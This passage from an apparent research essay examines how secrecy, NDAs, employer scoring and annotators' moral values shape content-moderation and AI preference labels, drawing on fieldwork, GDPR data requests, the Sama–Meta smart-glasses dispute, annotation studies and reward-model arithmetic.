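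Outside researchers can usually reach more people, too. Equidem, a British organisation, interviewed 113 workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), compared with seven for Asia's essay and more than 15 for Gebrekidan's report. Interviewing more people helps to show how widespread a harm is, but it wouldn't show much about how moderators read a rule unless the interviewers asked about that.

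### Objections, and how the organisers answer them

The most obvious objection is that 25 authors, all with some experience of organising, can't speak for a whole industry. Asia, for example, is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association. An annotator who thinks her client's guideline is sensible has little reason to join such a project, and neither does one who quietly ignores the guideline and wants to keep doing so. Both matter for finding out whose values the labels reflect.

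Miceli and colleagues don't claim to have a representative sample. They say they preferred organisers because they have the knowledge and contacts to deal with retaliation. They also reject the idea that research methods can be politically neutral, and they want the results to help workers organise. Safety is a good reason to prefer organisers, and some of the works may not have been possible otherwise, but the sample is still biased towards them.

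The workers who wrote the inquiries differ in their views. Miceli told Dachwitz that many of them were proud of contributing to technology and a safer internet. One worker supported neoliberal economic policies and criticised socialism, which troubled the organisers, whose project was inspired by Marx. The organisers describe the episode in their paper and ask whether they had wrongly assumed that workers would share their politics.

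Another objection is that the institutes shape what the workers write. The organisers concede that they intervened in the structure and editing of some works, and that each intervention risked weakening the worker's own voice. They see no way to remove this tension, so they try to be open about it. Academics have also made the opposite complaint, asking what the organisers had contributed if the workers had done the research.

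Publishing an author's notes or first draft alongside the finished work would let readers judge the editing. But the notes could identify interviewees, which may be too great a risk for people who have signed nondisclosure agreements.

Some of the project's authors also helped to write academic studies. Gebrekidan and Kauna Malgwi co-wrote *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of moderators' mental health in Africa. Malgwi, Mathenge and two more of the project's authors co-wrote *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026), which uses European data protection law. Their involvement probably makes these studies better informed, but it also means that agreement between the studies and the inquiries may not be independent confirmation.

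The method could tell us more about moral judgment than it has so far. The moderators in Germany rewrote Marx's questionnaire to suit their jobs and added questions on topics such as work-life balance. Another group could ask colleagues when they had last chosen a label they believed was wrong, and what they thought would have happened if they had chosen differently. A moderator might be much more honest with a longtime colleague than in an interview her employer had arranged.

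## What secrecy keeps fieldworkers from seeing, and the ways round it

A moderator may be breaking a contract if she tells a colleague about a label she believed was wrong. Many data workers have signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal what they see at work. Some never received a copy, so they can't check what they are allowed to say and may keep more secret than they have to.

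### What the agreements forbid

Tighanimine and colleagues obtained the agreements that two former moderators had signed with Sama. The first clause treats details about employees and anything related to the company's operations as confidential. The researchers take this to cover a moderator's own hours, tasks and performance standards, which she would need to discuss with colleagues to form a union. Another clause extends the duty of silence for five years after she leaves. A third lets the company ask a court to order her to stop talking, as well as claim money from her, and that threat can deter someone who has no lawyer even if the company never carries it out.

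Suppose a former moderator wants to tell a sociologist about a video of a father slapping his son. She left it up because the guideline allowed it, and she still thinks that was wrong. To explain this, she has to reveal the client's rule and her own decision, both of which concern the company's operations. By the time the five years are over, the client may have rewritten the rule many times, and she may have forgotten its wording.

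### Asking for one's own file

Tighanimine and colleagues used the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to get the agreements. It gives people the right to get a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, and to receive such data in a form they can take elsewhere. The organisation has a month to answer, or up to three for a complex request. The researchers argue that people outside Europe have these rights too, if the organisation has a base in the EU or moves personal data into or out of it. Sama had an office in the Netherlands, and Teleperformance, another outsourcing firm, has its headquarters in Paris.

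Five former workers requested their personal data between November 2024 and March 2025, three in Kenya from Teleperformance and two in Nigeria from Sama. A data protection officer at PersonalData.IO, a non-governmental organisation that ran the project with the African Content Moderators Union, helped them write the requests. Before writing, they looked up whom to contact and listed the data they remembered the company collecting. They first asked only whether the company held any data about them. Once it confirmed this, they listed the kinds of data they wanted. If it withheld something, they sent up to three reminders, the last of which invoked their fundamental rights.

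Sama accepted requests by email. Teleperformance made people use an online form on which they couldn't request both a copy and a portable version at once, and it replied from a no-reply address. One worker received a broken link to a new form.

Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied, not the GDPR. After the workers pointed to the companies' European operations, both sent at least part of what the workers had asked for. The companies did so in response to letters, without a court ruling, so another firm could still refuse and argue in court that the GDPR doesn't apply.

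| Worker and former employer | Main documents received | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Teleperformance | Appointment letter, data retention policy, data collection form | Usable payslips |
| 2, Teleperformance | Data retention policy, data collection form | Contract, usable payslips |
| 3, Teleperformance | Contract, offer letter, data collection form | Usable payslips |
| 4, Sama | Contract, NDA, offer letter, background checks | A performance rating, some payslips |
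| 5, Sama | Contract, NDA, training records, salary review | Offer letter, several background documents |

Teleperformance sent all three of its former workers a link to their payslips, but two no longer had a login and the third could not download the files. Sama left a page out of worker 4's agreement and supplied it only after a second request. The missing page contained clauses 4 to 11, including the five-year term and the threat of a court order.

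The contracts give few details of the work. Teleperformance described two of its workers as customer service representatives, although both moderated content. Sama's description of worker 5's duties didn't mention content moderation, but it did require "high affinity and cultural awareness of political and social situations" in the market she would cover. This suggests Sama wanted her local knowledge, but the quoted requirement doesn't show whether she could also judge posts by local morals.

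Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20 per cent of a month's gross salary for meeting targets, but the contracts don't specify the targets. The workers said they never saw their evaluation scores or learned how the company calculated them. A moderator who loses a bonus therefore can't tell whether the client disliked her judgment or her speed, and has to guess what to do differently.

None of the five received a guideline. A worker probably has no right to one under this law, because it isn't data about a particular person, but she could ask for a list of her decisions that reviewers overturned, which is data about her. Researchers could use such lists to find out whether devout moderators lose more points over swimwear than their colleagues do. A company might refuse because the posts are confidential or belong to other people. Moderators would also have to ask while still employed or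 soon after leaving, because Teleperformance told worker 2 that it had deleted performance reviews and training records some time after people left.

All five workers had already spoken publicly about their conditions. Someone who still hopes to work in the industry would risk more by sending the same letters. The researchers present the study as a demonstration of the method, not a representative sample.

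### How researchers reached the workers

A researcher can also ask a firm for permission to visit. When Miceli and colleagues did this, impact sourcing firms responded most openly. These firms present their hiring as a social benefit, so they have a reason to welcome visitors. A firm that wants to hide its working conditions is more likely to refuse, so researchers who depend on permission will tend to see the better-run workplaces.

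At both annotation firms, the researcher and a company representative signed an NDA before the fieldwork began. The team could describe the annotators' desks, meetings and doubts, but the NDAs restricted what it could publish, particularly about the firms' clients. This limit was awkward because the study concluded that clients had the most power and largely decided what labels meant.

Muldoon and colleagues also had a firm's cooperation, and the firm, Sama, benefited. It changed 24 policies after talking to the researchers, and its Fairwork score improved. But Tighanimine and colleagues report that the score fell back from five to three in the 2024/2025 evaluation.

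Sana Ahmad approached people across the Indian industry. In *A risk worth taking*, a blog post about her doctoral project, she complained that researchers lacked access to companies' policies and workers' testimony. Many of the people she contacted in India didn't know the term "content moderation". Anyone searching by job title would have had similar trouble finding the moderators at Teleperformance, who were called customer service representatives. Some interviewees also treated her in a biased way because she was a woman.

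Ahmad still managed 38 interviews, but only about a quarter of the interviews in her later study were with moderators. She learned a lot about contracts and daily targets, which managers can describe well. Managers are less reliable on what moderators think in the few seconds before deleting a post.

The directors of *The Cleaners* went to the workers instead. According to Cabana, they started in 2015 and spent eight months travelling between Berlin and Manila to find the companies and win over employees who might appear on camera. A moderator who finds the job merely boring has little reason to risk appearing in a film. Those who agreed may have been unusually proud of the work or unusually disturbed by it, which may partly explain the film's strong language of sin and duty.

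These routes bias the evidence in different ways. Managers who let researchers in can steer them towards contented workers, while film-makers and journalists mostly meet people with grievances. Where the two groups' accounts agree, they are more believable, because neither group had much reason to support the other. Annotators at firms that had invited researchers and former moderators with grievances both describe reviewers who overruled them and scores that discouraged them from arguing.

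### A map made from outside

Researchers can learn some things about the industry without entering a firm. In the first phase of a seven-month project that began in August 2024, Pidoux and colleagues tried to work out which companies do data work in Africa and for whom. Members of the African Content Moderators Union pooled what they knew in weekly online meetings, and the group checked it against company websites. The members' knowledge was essential because firms change their names and often advertise moderation as call-centre services.

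Pidoux and colleagues identified 17 firms, but only ten had active operations in Africa. Some of the others, such as Toloka AI, hire Africans remotely and have no office there for a researcher to visit. Six of the 17 had their headquarters in Africa. The team found client information for only seven of the 17, so the map can't show whose guidelines workers at the remaining ten apply.

Some of the staff figures are also unreliable. Pidoux and colleagues list 3,047,956 employees for Africashore, more than Walmart employs. The 410,000 they give for Teleperformance Nigeria is presumably the group's worldwide staff. These errors don't affect the list of countries, but the figures can't be used to estimate how many people do this work.

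The union circulated the study's questionnaire through its own network. Of the 81 people who answered, 67 were unemployed. Of the 68 who named an employer, 48 had worked for Sama, and of the 66 who gave a location, 62 were in Kenya. The results therefore mostly describe former Sama moderators in Kenya.

Of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work, 42 named strict confidentiality agreements and 52 named fear of reprisals for speaking up, so many would probably keep quiet even without the agreements. Forty respondents complained of unclear job expectations. Some may have meant unclear guidelines, but others may have meant their shifts or their chances of promotion. The questionnaire covered employment history, contracts and working conditions, so it offers little evidence of how anyone decided what counted as hateful or obscene.

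### Meta's glasses and the end of Sama's contract

A dispute in 2026 showed the risks of speaking out much more clearly. In late February, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that Sama's workers in Nairobi were reviewing videos from Meta's smart glasses. The workers labelled the footage to train Meta's AI to interpret what the glasses recorded (*Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*, The Next Web). Some of it showed people undressing, using the toilet or having sex. *Nach Enthüllungen zur Überwachungsbrille*, an article on a German news site, reports about 30 sources at Sama.

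One worker thought the people in the videos didn't know they were recording, according to NDTV's *Meta Fires Kenyan Company Whose Workers Revealed Ray-Ban AI Glasses Recorded Users*. Another said that workers understood they were looking at someone's private life but had to carry on: "If you start asking questions, you are gone." Moral objections like this don't show up in the data, because an annotator who believes that a woman never agreed to be filmed in her bedroom will still draw a box around the bed and label it.

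Only workers' accounts describe what happened next inside Sama. A woman Arends calls Grace, who had worked there for over a decade, said that Meta emptied the work queues around midnight on the day the story came out. She said a search for the leakers followed, with the warning "if we find you, we are going to deal with you", but she didn't make clear who gave the warning. Neither company answered Arends's request for comment. Meta has confirmed that it paused the work to look into the claims, but dated the pause to March.

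HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) reports that Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating the glasses. Meta then gave Sama notice that it was ending the contract. Sama tried and failed to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), and on 16 April it announced 1,108 redundancies. The German article, citing the Guardian, says the workers had six days' notice.

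Meta and Sama disagree about why Meta ended the work. Meta told the BBC, in a report republished as MyJoyOnline's *Meta in row after workers who say they saw smart glasses users*, that Sama didn't meet its standards. Sama replied that it had consistently met them and that nobody had notified it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, who had talked to workers on the contract, believed Meta wanted to stop people speaking about human review of the footage. He suspected the standards Meta meant were "standards of secrecy". He isn't a neutral observer, because he is a petitioner in the moderators' lawsuit over Sama's earlier contract with Meta.

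Kamau (a pseudonym), a worker who lost his job, gave a less dramatic version. He told Diario de León, in *La cara oculta de la IA de Meta*, that the project did include intimate footage but that people had exaggerated it. He said one or more former workers had passed confidential information to outsiders. He also said that Sama had told staff their yearly contracts would shrink to one or two months from 2026, and that many contracts were not renewed from January. If he is right, workers were already losing their jobs before the Swedish report.

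The order of events makes retaliation plausible but doesn't prove it. Meta's explanation and Wambalo's could both be true. If confidentiality was one of the standards Meta had in mind, workers who described users' bedrooms to journalists had broken it, and Meta could say it was protecting those users. But if the workers had kept quiet, the users might not have learned that strangers were watching. Whatever the reason for the redundancies, an annotator elsewhere who hears about them has a good reason not to talk to a researcher.

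On 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors. Much of what outsiders know about African data work comes from Sama's offices and former staff. Its quality reports and records of disputed labels, if it kept them, could be lost in the liquidation. Former workers may feel freer to talk once the company no longer exists, but they would need legal advice on whether someone else could enforce the agreements they signed.

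### How far the reasons for secrecy reach

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. In her blog post, Ahmad reports that social media companies say they are protecting moderators' identities and the companies' own technology, or avoiding further liability for moderators. Meta stresses that photos and videos are private to users. A moderator in Roberts's research said his company hid its rules so that users could not find ways around them.

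A firm can protect users' privacy and still let a researcher study how annotators apply a guideline. Instead of showing her footage of someone's bedroom, it could give her and the annotators staged videos made with consenting actors, and let her watch the annotators decide. Protecting users' privacy also doesn't require secrecy about a moderator's pay or accuracy target.

Moderators' safety matters too, especially if they remove posts by armed groups from their own region. This is a reason to let them speak anonymously, but not to forbid them to speak at all, since some have decided the risk is worth taking.

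The worry about users gaming the rules is reasonable for exact thresholds. Suppose a platform removed any picture in which bare skin filled more than 40 per cent of the frame. A pornographer who knew this could crop his pictures to 39 per cent. It's harder to see how anyone could exploit the Workerhub rule that excluded antisemitic images from the label "racist". Publishing that rule would mainly have exposed the client to criticism. Rules are also of little use to cheats once a company has replaced them, so it could publish its old guidelines after a year or two.

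Commercial secrecy could cover much more, because almost anything about how a company makes its product could help a competitor. The client in Sofia treated even a list of car damage as a strategic advantage. A company that sells a chatbot might well feel the same about its instructions on what makes an answer kind or honest. But the Sofia firm let Miceli and colleagues watch the work and publish what they learned about how annotators made decisions, without the details of the list. None of these reasons explains why workers should have to invoke European law to get a copy of their own contract.

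### Where fieldwork on preference labels is thin

Fieldworkers in Buenos Aires, Sofia and India observed in detail how people label cars, faces, shop products and social media posts. None of them describes watching raters compare two answers for a leading AI laboratory. Other researchers may have done so, but the fieldwork on annotation and moderation can't replace such observation, because a client who asks for comparisons may want the rater's own opinion.

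The available evidence on raters is mostly fragmentary. Surge AI's leaked guideline shows what one company wanted from raters, and Joan Kinyua of the Data Labelers Association recalled in an interview how she chose between answers in Kiswahili. MyJoyOnline reports that some of the Sama workers on the glasses project also read transcripts of users' conversations with Meta's AI to check that it had answered adequately. That work is close to preference rating, but the report doesn't cover what counted as adequate or what happened when two workers disagreed.

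In the damaged-car case, a reader can follow a label from the client's PDF through Ali's daily corrections to Eva's final check. For a preference label, the fragments give a guideline and a rater's recollections but leave out most of what happens in between, such as whom a rater asks when she is unsure and whether anyone marks her choice as wrong.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether he should report his brother for tax fraud. One answer urges him to talk to his brother first, and the other tells him to report the fraud. A rater who puts family first chooses the first answer, and her score falls because a reviewer preferred the second. A week later, she sees a similar question about a cousin. If she now chooses the answer she disagrees with, her label records the reviewer's morals instead of her own. The two labels would look equally sincere in the dataset, and only someone who had watched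 her or talked to her about both choices could tell which one reflected her own view.

Many raters work from home as contractors, so a researcher would have no office to visit. But Chatterjee and colleagues watched Indian moderators over shared screens, which would also work for raters who had permission to take part. A laboratory could let a researcher count how often raters changed their choices after a correction, and ask them why, if she agreed not to publish any prompts or answers. The agreement would be much like the one Miceli and colleagues signed.

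## Annotation experiments and surveys: do moral values change the labels

Researchers who can't get access to a firm can recruit annotators themselves. They can ask each person about her moral values, show everyone the same comments and keep every label without a client objecting. But they can't easily recreate a job in which someone can lose her bonus over an unpopular label.

### What a low agreement score can mean

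Many of these studies measure how often annotators agree. For two annotators, a common measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each call half of 100 comments offensive, and they agree on 70. If they had labelled at random, both would have chosen "offensive" for about 25 comments and "not offensive" for another 25, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for more than two annotators.

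Two careless annotators could easily get a kappa of 0.4. If they read 40 out of 100 comments properly and agree on those, then guess at the other 60, they will match on about 30 of the guesses and agree on about 70 comments overall.

Two careful annotators could get the same score, matching on 70 comments and disagreeing only about 30 jokes. The first, who is devout, might object to 15 jokes about God, and the second to 15 jokes about wives, with each finding the other's 15 harmless.

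A researcher could tell these pairs apart by showing them the same comments a month later. The careful annotators would probably object to the same jokes again, but the guessers would repeat only about 70 of their own labels. Raters who compare chatbots' answers can be inconsistent too, so disagreement between raters doesn't always come from a difference in values.

### D3CODE: 4,309 people in 21 countries

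*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected moral values and labels from 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. The sample did not include Kenya or the Philippines, and the only sub-Saharan African countries were Ghana and Nigeria. The study is now an older one, and the preprint still contains some placeholder text.

Each participant rated 40 English social media comments, from a set of 4,554, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The researchers chose half of the comments because they were likely to divide people, and another 40 per cent because they mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion. The rest contained moral language. The researchers removed anyone who found harmless test comments offensive, such as "Ditto to everything said here."

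Participants then answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about six moral concerns: care for others, equality, proportionality (people should get what they have earned), respect for authority, loyalty to one's group, and purity of body and spirit. Each person got a score from 1 to 5 on each concern.

The researchers used a clustering program to sort people with similar scores into six groups, which were unevenly spread across the world. The group that agreed most with all six concerns came mostly from sub-Saharan Africa, the Arab countries, and India and Singapore. The smallest group, mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and East Asia, agreed least with most of the concerns. This is good evidence that moral values differ between regions, although some of the difference may come from people who tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire.

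Davani and colleagues tested whether these differences affected the labels by dividing the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders. A ratio above 1 means members agree with one another more than with outsiders.

| Grouping | Highest ratio | Lowest ratio | Agreement within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight regions | 1.36 (sub-Saharan Africa) | 1.00 (East Asia and Vietnam) | 0.09 to 0.14 |
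| Six moral groups | 1.46 (a group with low scores on all six concerns) | 0.75 (the group that agreed least with most concerns) | 0.07 to 0.18 |

Region predicted agreement more reliably than moral group, since no region had a ratio below 1. One moral group was more united than any region, but members of another agreed more with outsiders than with each other. The low agreement within groups, shown in the last column, matters at least as much. People agreed very little even with members of their own group, so a client who hired only Nigerians and Ghanaians would still get a lot of disagreement.

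These ratios describe how much the members of each group agreed with one another. They don't measure how well a person's region or moral scores would predict their labels, so they can't show which of the two matters more. Region and moral scores also overlap, because people with similar scores often live in the same regions. Davani and colleagues write that individual moral values shape the regional differences, but to establish this they would need to compare people with the same scores in different regions, such as a Ghanaian woman and a Dutch woman who both care strongly about purity.

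One of the most divisive comments was a question about whether public support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changed God's law. Most raters in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries, and India and Singapore found it offensive, while most in Western Europe, Oceania, East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa did not. The Ghanaians and Nigerians mostly agreed with the Western Europeans, although the two regions' moral scores tended to be very different.

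People may also have chosen the same label for opposite reasons. A gay man in Toronto might object that the comment treats his marriage as a sin, while a devout woman in Cairo might object that it discusses God's law alongside theft. On average, fewer than five people per region rated each comment, so a region's overall label for any one comment could easily have been the opposite.

Participants could also choose "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. The comments were American, so Americans are unlikely to have found them harder to follow than Nigerians did. Perhaps Americans were more willing to admit that they didn't understand a comment, in which case some of the labels from other regions were guesses.

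### Fact-checkers who could change the categories

Participants in D3CODE could say what they thought of a comment but had no influence over the categories. Thirteen fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya had more authority in a research project for which they collected and labelled 20,297 posts they considered extreme. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) describes the technical side of the project, and *Ethical Scaling for Content Moderation* (Udupa, Maronikolakis and colleagues, 2022) describes the discussions behind the labels.

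The fact-checkers labeled each post by the group it attacked and by one of three levels of severity. "Derogatory" posts were uncivil but could usually stay up. "Exclusionary" posts called for or implied the exclusion of a vulnerable group, and "dangerous" posts had a reasonable chance of leading to harm.

The Brazilians asked the researchers to add women to the list of groups. In Kenya, one fact-checker counted the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin as ethnic minorities because most other groups were pitted against them. The other refused because the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin were the two largest groups and well represented in positions of power. The two fact-checkers eventually agreed on a new label, "large ethnic group", and the team rechecked the posts it might affect. By contrast, when Elisabeth's team in Buenos Aires misread a client's purpose, she concluded that she had been wrong.

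The researchers still settled some questions themselves. An Indian fact-checker asked whether attacks on a right-wing group in Kerala, where it was a minority, counted as exclusionary. The researchers immediately answered that such a group did not deserve protection just for being a regional minority, and that its own language was dehumanizing. Many people would disagree, and a fact-checker who did would have been in much the same position as an annotator working for a client.

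A second fact-checker from the same country relabelled about half of the posts. The two chose the same severity for 63 per cent of them, but kappa was only 0.23. Nearly two-thirds of all the posts were labelled "derogatory", so random labelling in the same proportions would have matched about half the time. The fact-checkers agreed much more on which group a post attacked, with a kappa of 0.69.

Carelessness or cultural difference probably doesn't explain this disagreement. The fact-checkers were experienced and came from the same country as the colleague who checked their labels. Udupa and colleagues had also chosen them for their broad commitment to social justice. People who share a general moral outlook can evidently still disagree about how bad a particular insult is.

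Some of the disagreement was about facts. One Indian fact-checker thought the Hindi phrase "ke naam par" ("in the name of") was nationalistic but harmless. A colleague explained that people also used it to mock members of lower castes for taking university places and jobs reserved for them. Once the first fact-checker knew this, he could see the insult without changing his moral values.

The German team labeled 16 of 4,999 posts "dangerous", while the Indian team labeled 1,361 of 5,008 that way. Maronikolakis and colleagues attribute the low German figure to stricter controls on speech in Germany, which would leave fewer dangerous posts to find. A German fact-checker gave Udupa and colleagues another reason. Under the definition, a post was dangerous only if its author had a lot of influence over the audience, but the fact-checkers had not collected information about authors and, to protect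 people's data, were not allowed to record who they were.

The German participants may therefore have read the rule literally, while the Indian participants used the post to judge how influential its author was. If so, much of the difference between the two countries comes from how strictly people follow a definition. A researcher who saw only the totals might have concluded that Indians are more easily alarmed.

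### Gender talk in India, Kenya and Nigeria

A newer dataset, *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), includes two of the countries where much commercial annotation takes place. It contains 9,600 YouTube comments, 3,200 each from channels in India, Kenya and Nigeria. For each comment, three people from the country in question labelled whether it referred to gender and, if so, whether the reference was positive, negative or neutral.

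These annotators had detailed rules, more like those in an outsourcing firm. Under the rules, "He's the man of the house" was negative because it enforced a gender role, and "Women are strong, but emotional" was also negative. An annotator who believed that a husband should lead his family had to put that belief aside or break the rule.

Agreement on whether a comment was positive, negative or neutral was highest in India (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83), followed by Kenya (0.72) and Nigeria (0.49). No two annotators chose the same answer for 306 Nigerian comments, or 19 per cent of those about gender, compared with 42 comments in Kenya and 14 in India.

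Koch and colleagues attribute such cases to normative ambiguity, meaning that people can reasonably read the same comment as a description, a compliment or a stereotype. One of their examples is "man must hustle". A young man might take it as encouragement, his sister as a fact about the price of rent, and their aunt as a demand that no one makes of women, even if all three understand the words.

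Language may explain some of the other cases. Another of the examples is "nwanyi oma", Igbo for "good woman", but the Nigerian annotators listed only English, Hausa and Yoruba as their languages. About 7 per cent of the Nigerian comments contained Igbo. The annotators could use translation tools, but the translation "good woman" may not show whether the writer is praising her kindness or her obedience.

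The teams were also very small. The three Indians were students in their twenties, while the three Nigerians were in their thirties and forties and had backgrounds in computing, business and medicine. With three different Nigerians, the score might have been much higher. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that such small teams can't represent their countries.

Koch and colleagues kept every annotator's answers but excluded the unresolved comments when they tested how well models classified tone. Nearly a fifth of the Nigerian comments about gender therefore had no influence on the result. A commercial client who keeps only the majority label would miss the same disagreements and have no individual answers to go back to.

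### Asking annotators to reflect on their own lives

If annotators' experiences affect their labels, reminding them of those experiences should change the labels they choose. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested this with 104 people in the United States and Canada. Munir had already led the review that criticised researchers for treating disagreement as noise, so she began the study with a view on the question.

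The researchers wrote 30 posts about immigration, religion or gender that contained no slurs and could pass for ordinary opinion. Each participant rated ten of them for harm on a five-point scale and explained every rating. Half of the participants had direct experience of the subject, such as having migrated.

Before rating the posts, 60 participants read a short story about a local dispute, such as a town meeting over housing for migrants. A chatbot then asked them how the story related to their own lives. Software turned their answers into a first-person account of about 170 words, which they could reread while rating. The other 44 participants rated the posts without these steps.

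| Measure | With reflection | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Posts rated "clearly harmful" | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| Posts rated "not harmful" | 17.3% | 23.2% |
| How relevant the post felt to their own life (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.066 | 0.111 |

People who had reflected found the posts more harmful on average, but they agreed with each other less. On gender, the average rating barely changed but the ratings spread out, which suggests that reflection made some people stricter and others more lenient. Munir and colleagues also studied 240 of the written explanations. About half of those from the reflection group appealed to the rater's own experience, identity or familiarity with such talk, compared with about a fifth in the other group. Far fewer relied on the literal wording alone.

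Across the three subjects combined, direct experience made the posts feel more relevant to people's own lives but made no clear difference to their harm ratings. A client who recruits annotators by background may therefore get less varied ratings than expected, unless the task also gives annotators a reason to draw on that background.

The study is small, and its authors call it preliminary. The differences in harm and relevance only just reach statistical significance. Participants may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to find harm, although that would probably have made them agree more. The chatbot could also have nudged participants towards certain memories. Because the researchers chose posts that people with different backgrounds would read differently, the effect on ordinary comments is likely to be smaller.

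In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to note how their ethnicity, gender and ability had affected their lives, then rate the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement. Afterwards, the workers marked the passages that had influenced them and explained the role their identity had played. Five also gave interviews.

One woman first rated the job advertisement "very fair". When she went back to it, she noticed that it required native English speakers, which could exclude bilingual people who spoke perfect English. If the task had ended with the rating, as annotation tasks usually do, the dataset would have recorded only her first impression. One woman said the skincare advertisement's promise of "flawless fairness" made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another felt it was telling her she wasn't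 pretty enough.

Some workers found it painful to recall discrimination or awkward to admit their advantages. Others wrote a word or two and moved on. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much reflection changed the ratings. It does show that some people's first answer differs from the one they give after reflection, and that asking them to reflect takes time and can upset them.

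### From free answers to commercial labels

The volunteers in these studies faced little penalty for disagreeing. Davani and colleagues removed anyone who failed their test comments, but nobody lost points for finding a joke about God offensive. In an outsourcing firm, annotators face pressure from trainers, reviewers and scoring to give the same answer. Time matters as well. Participants in the reflection experiment spent roughly three and a half minutes on each post, while the moderators at Sama had 50 seconds.

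Agreement was highest in the study with the most detailed rules:

| Study | What guided the annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Davani and colleagues | Their own sense of what is offensive, plus a short definition for half of them | 0.09 to 0.14 within regions |
| Munir and colleagues | Their own reading of each post | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Maronikolakis and colleagues | Shared definitions that they could challenge | 0.24 on severity |
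| Koch and colleagues | Detailed shared rules | 0.49 to 0.83 on tone |

The rules are one possible reason for this pattern, and the choice of material is another. Davani et al. and Munir et al. chose divisive comments, and the fact-checkers collected only extreme posts, whereas many of the YouTube comments were easy to classify. D3CODE could have provided a better test, because half of its participants received a definition of extremely offensive language and half relied on their own. But Davani et al. don't report whether the definition made labels from different regions more similar.

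Strong moral differences could almost disappear from commercial labels, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that 40 per cent of a large workforce privately consider bikini photographs indecent, and the client does not. Three randomly chosen annotators label each photograph, and the majority decides. If everyone judges by their own standards, at least two of the three will call the photograph indecent about 35 per cent of the time.

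Suppose that training and lost bonuses persuade nine out of ten of the disapproving annotators to follow the client's rule. Only 4 per cent of the workforce will then label by their own moral views, and the majority vote will be "indecent" for about one photograph in 200. Any two annotators will agree on 92 per cent of the photographs, up from 52 per cent. An outsider might conclude that all the annotators see nothing wrong with bikinis, although 40 per cent of them still disapprove.

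The surveys and the fieldwork can therefore both be right. People's moral values differ and probably affect labels when people answer freely, but an employer can remove most of that effect without changing anyone's values. However, the calculation depends on reviewers enforcing the client's rule. If they also think bikinis are indecent, or if nobody checks the labels, the result could stay close to 35 per cent.

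The reflection exercises would be hard to introduce in such a workplace. Munir and colleagues point out that quality checks based on agreement penalise the variety in labels that their method is meant to bring out. An annotator who had spent ten minutes recalling how her neighbours treated her as a migrant might label a post more thoughtfully but lose points because her label differed from other annotators' labels.

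Researchers recruited the annotators for all of these studies, so none of the studies measured how much moral differences still affect labels in a commercial firm. To measure this, a researcher could have a firm's annotators label the same 200 comments twice, first under the client's rules with the usual scoring, and then according to their own opinion, with a promise that neither the firm nor the client would see the second set of answers. The annotators would also fill in the moral questionnaire. If their moral scores predicted the private labels but not the official ones, the firm's training and checks would be the likely reason. If the scores predicted both, annotators' moral values would still be affecting the labels the client receives.

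## Developers' papers and reanalysed preference data: whose values the labels encode

Developers who train a chatbot on preference labels decide which raters to keep and how to combine their answers. These decisions can turn a divided opinion into a strong preference, even if every rater answers sincerely. Fieldworkers have rarely observed preference raters at work, so most of the evidence comes from developers' papers, other researchers' reanalyses of datasets, and the arithmetic of reward models.

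### How choices become a reward

A reward model gives each answer a number, called its reward. The difference between two rewards gives the predicted chance that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

If the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is 50 per cent. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, 95 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. For a single pair of answers, the best-fitting gap between A's reward and B's is the natural logarithm of the ratio of raters who chose A to raters who chose B.

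Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should marry a man her parents dislike. Answer A tells her the decision is hers alone. Answer B suggests she first ask an uncle her parents respect to talk to them. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B, so the fitted gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

Now suppose the developer's staff prefer A. They test the raters on similar questions and drop those who disagree with them too often, which removes 30 of the 40 who preferred B. With 60 raters left for A and 10 for B, the gap rises to ln 6, or about 1.79. The reward model now predicts that 86 per cent of raters will prefer A, although only 60 per cent of the original group did and no rater has changed her mind or given a false answer.

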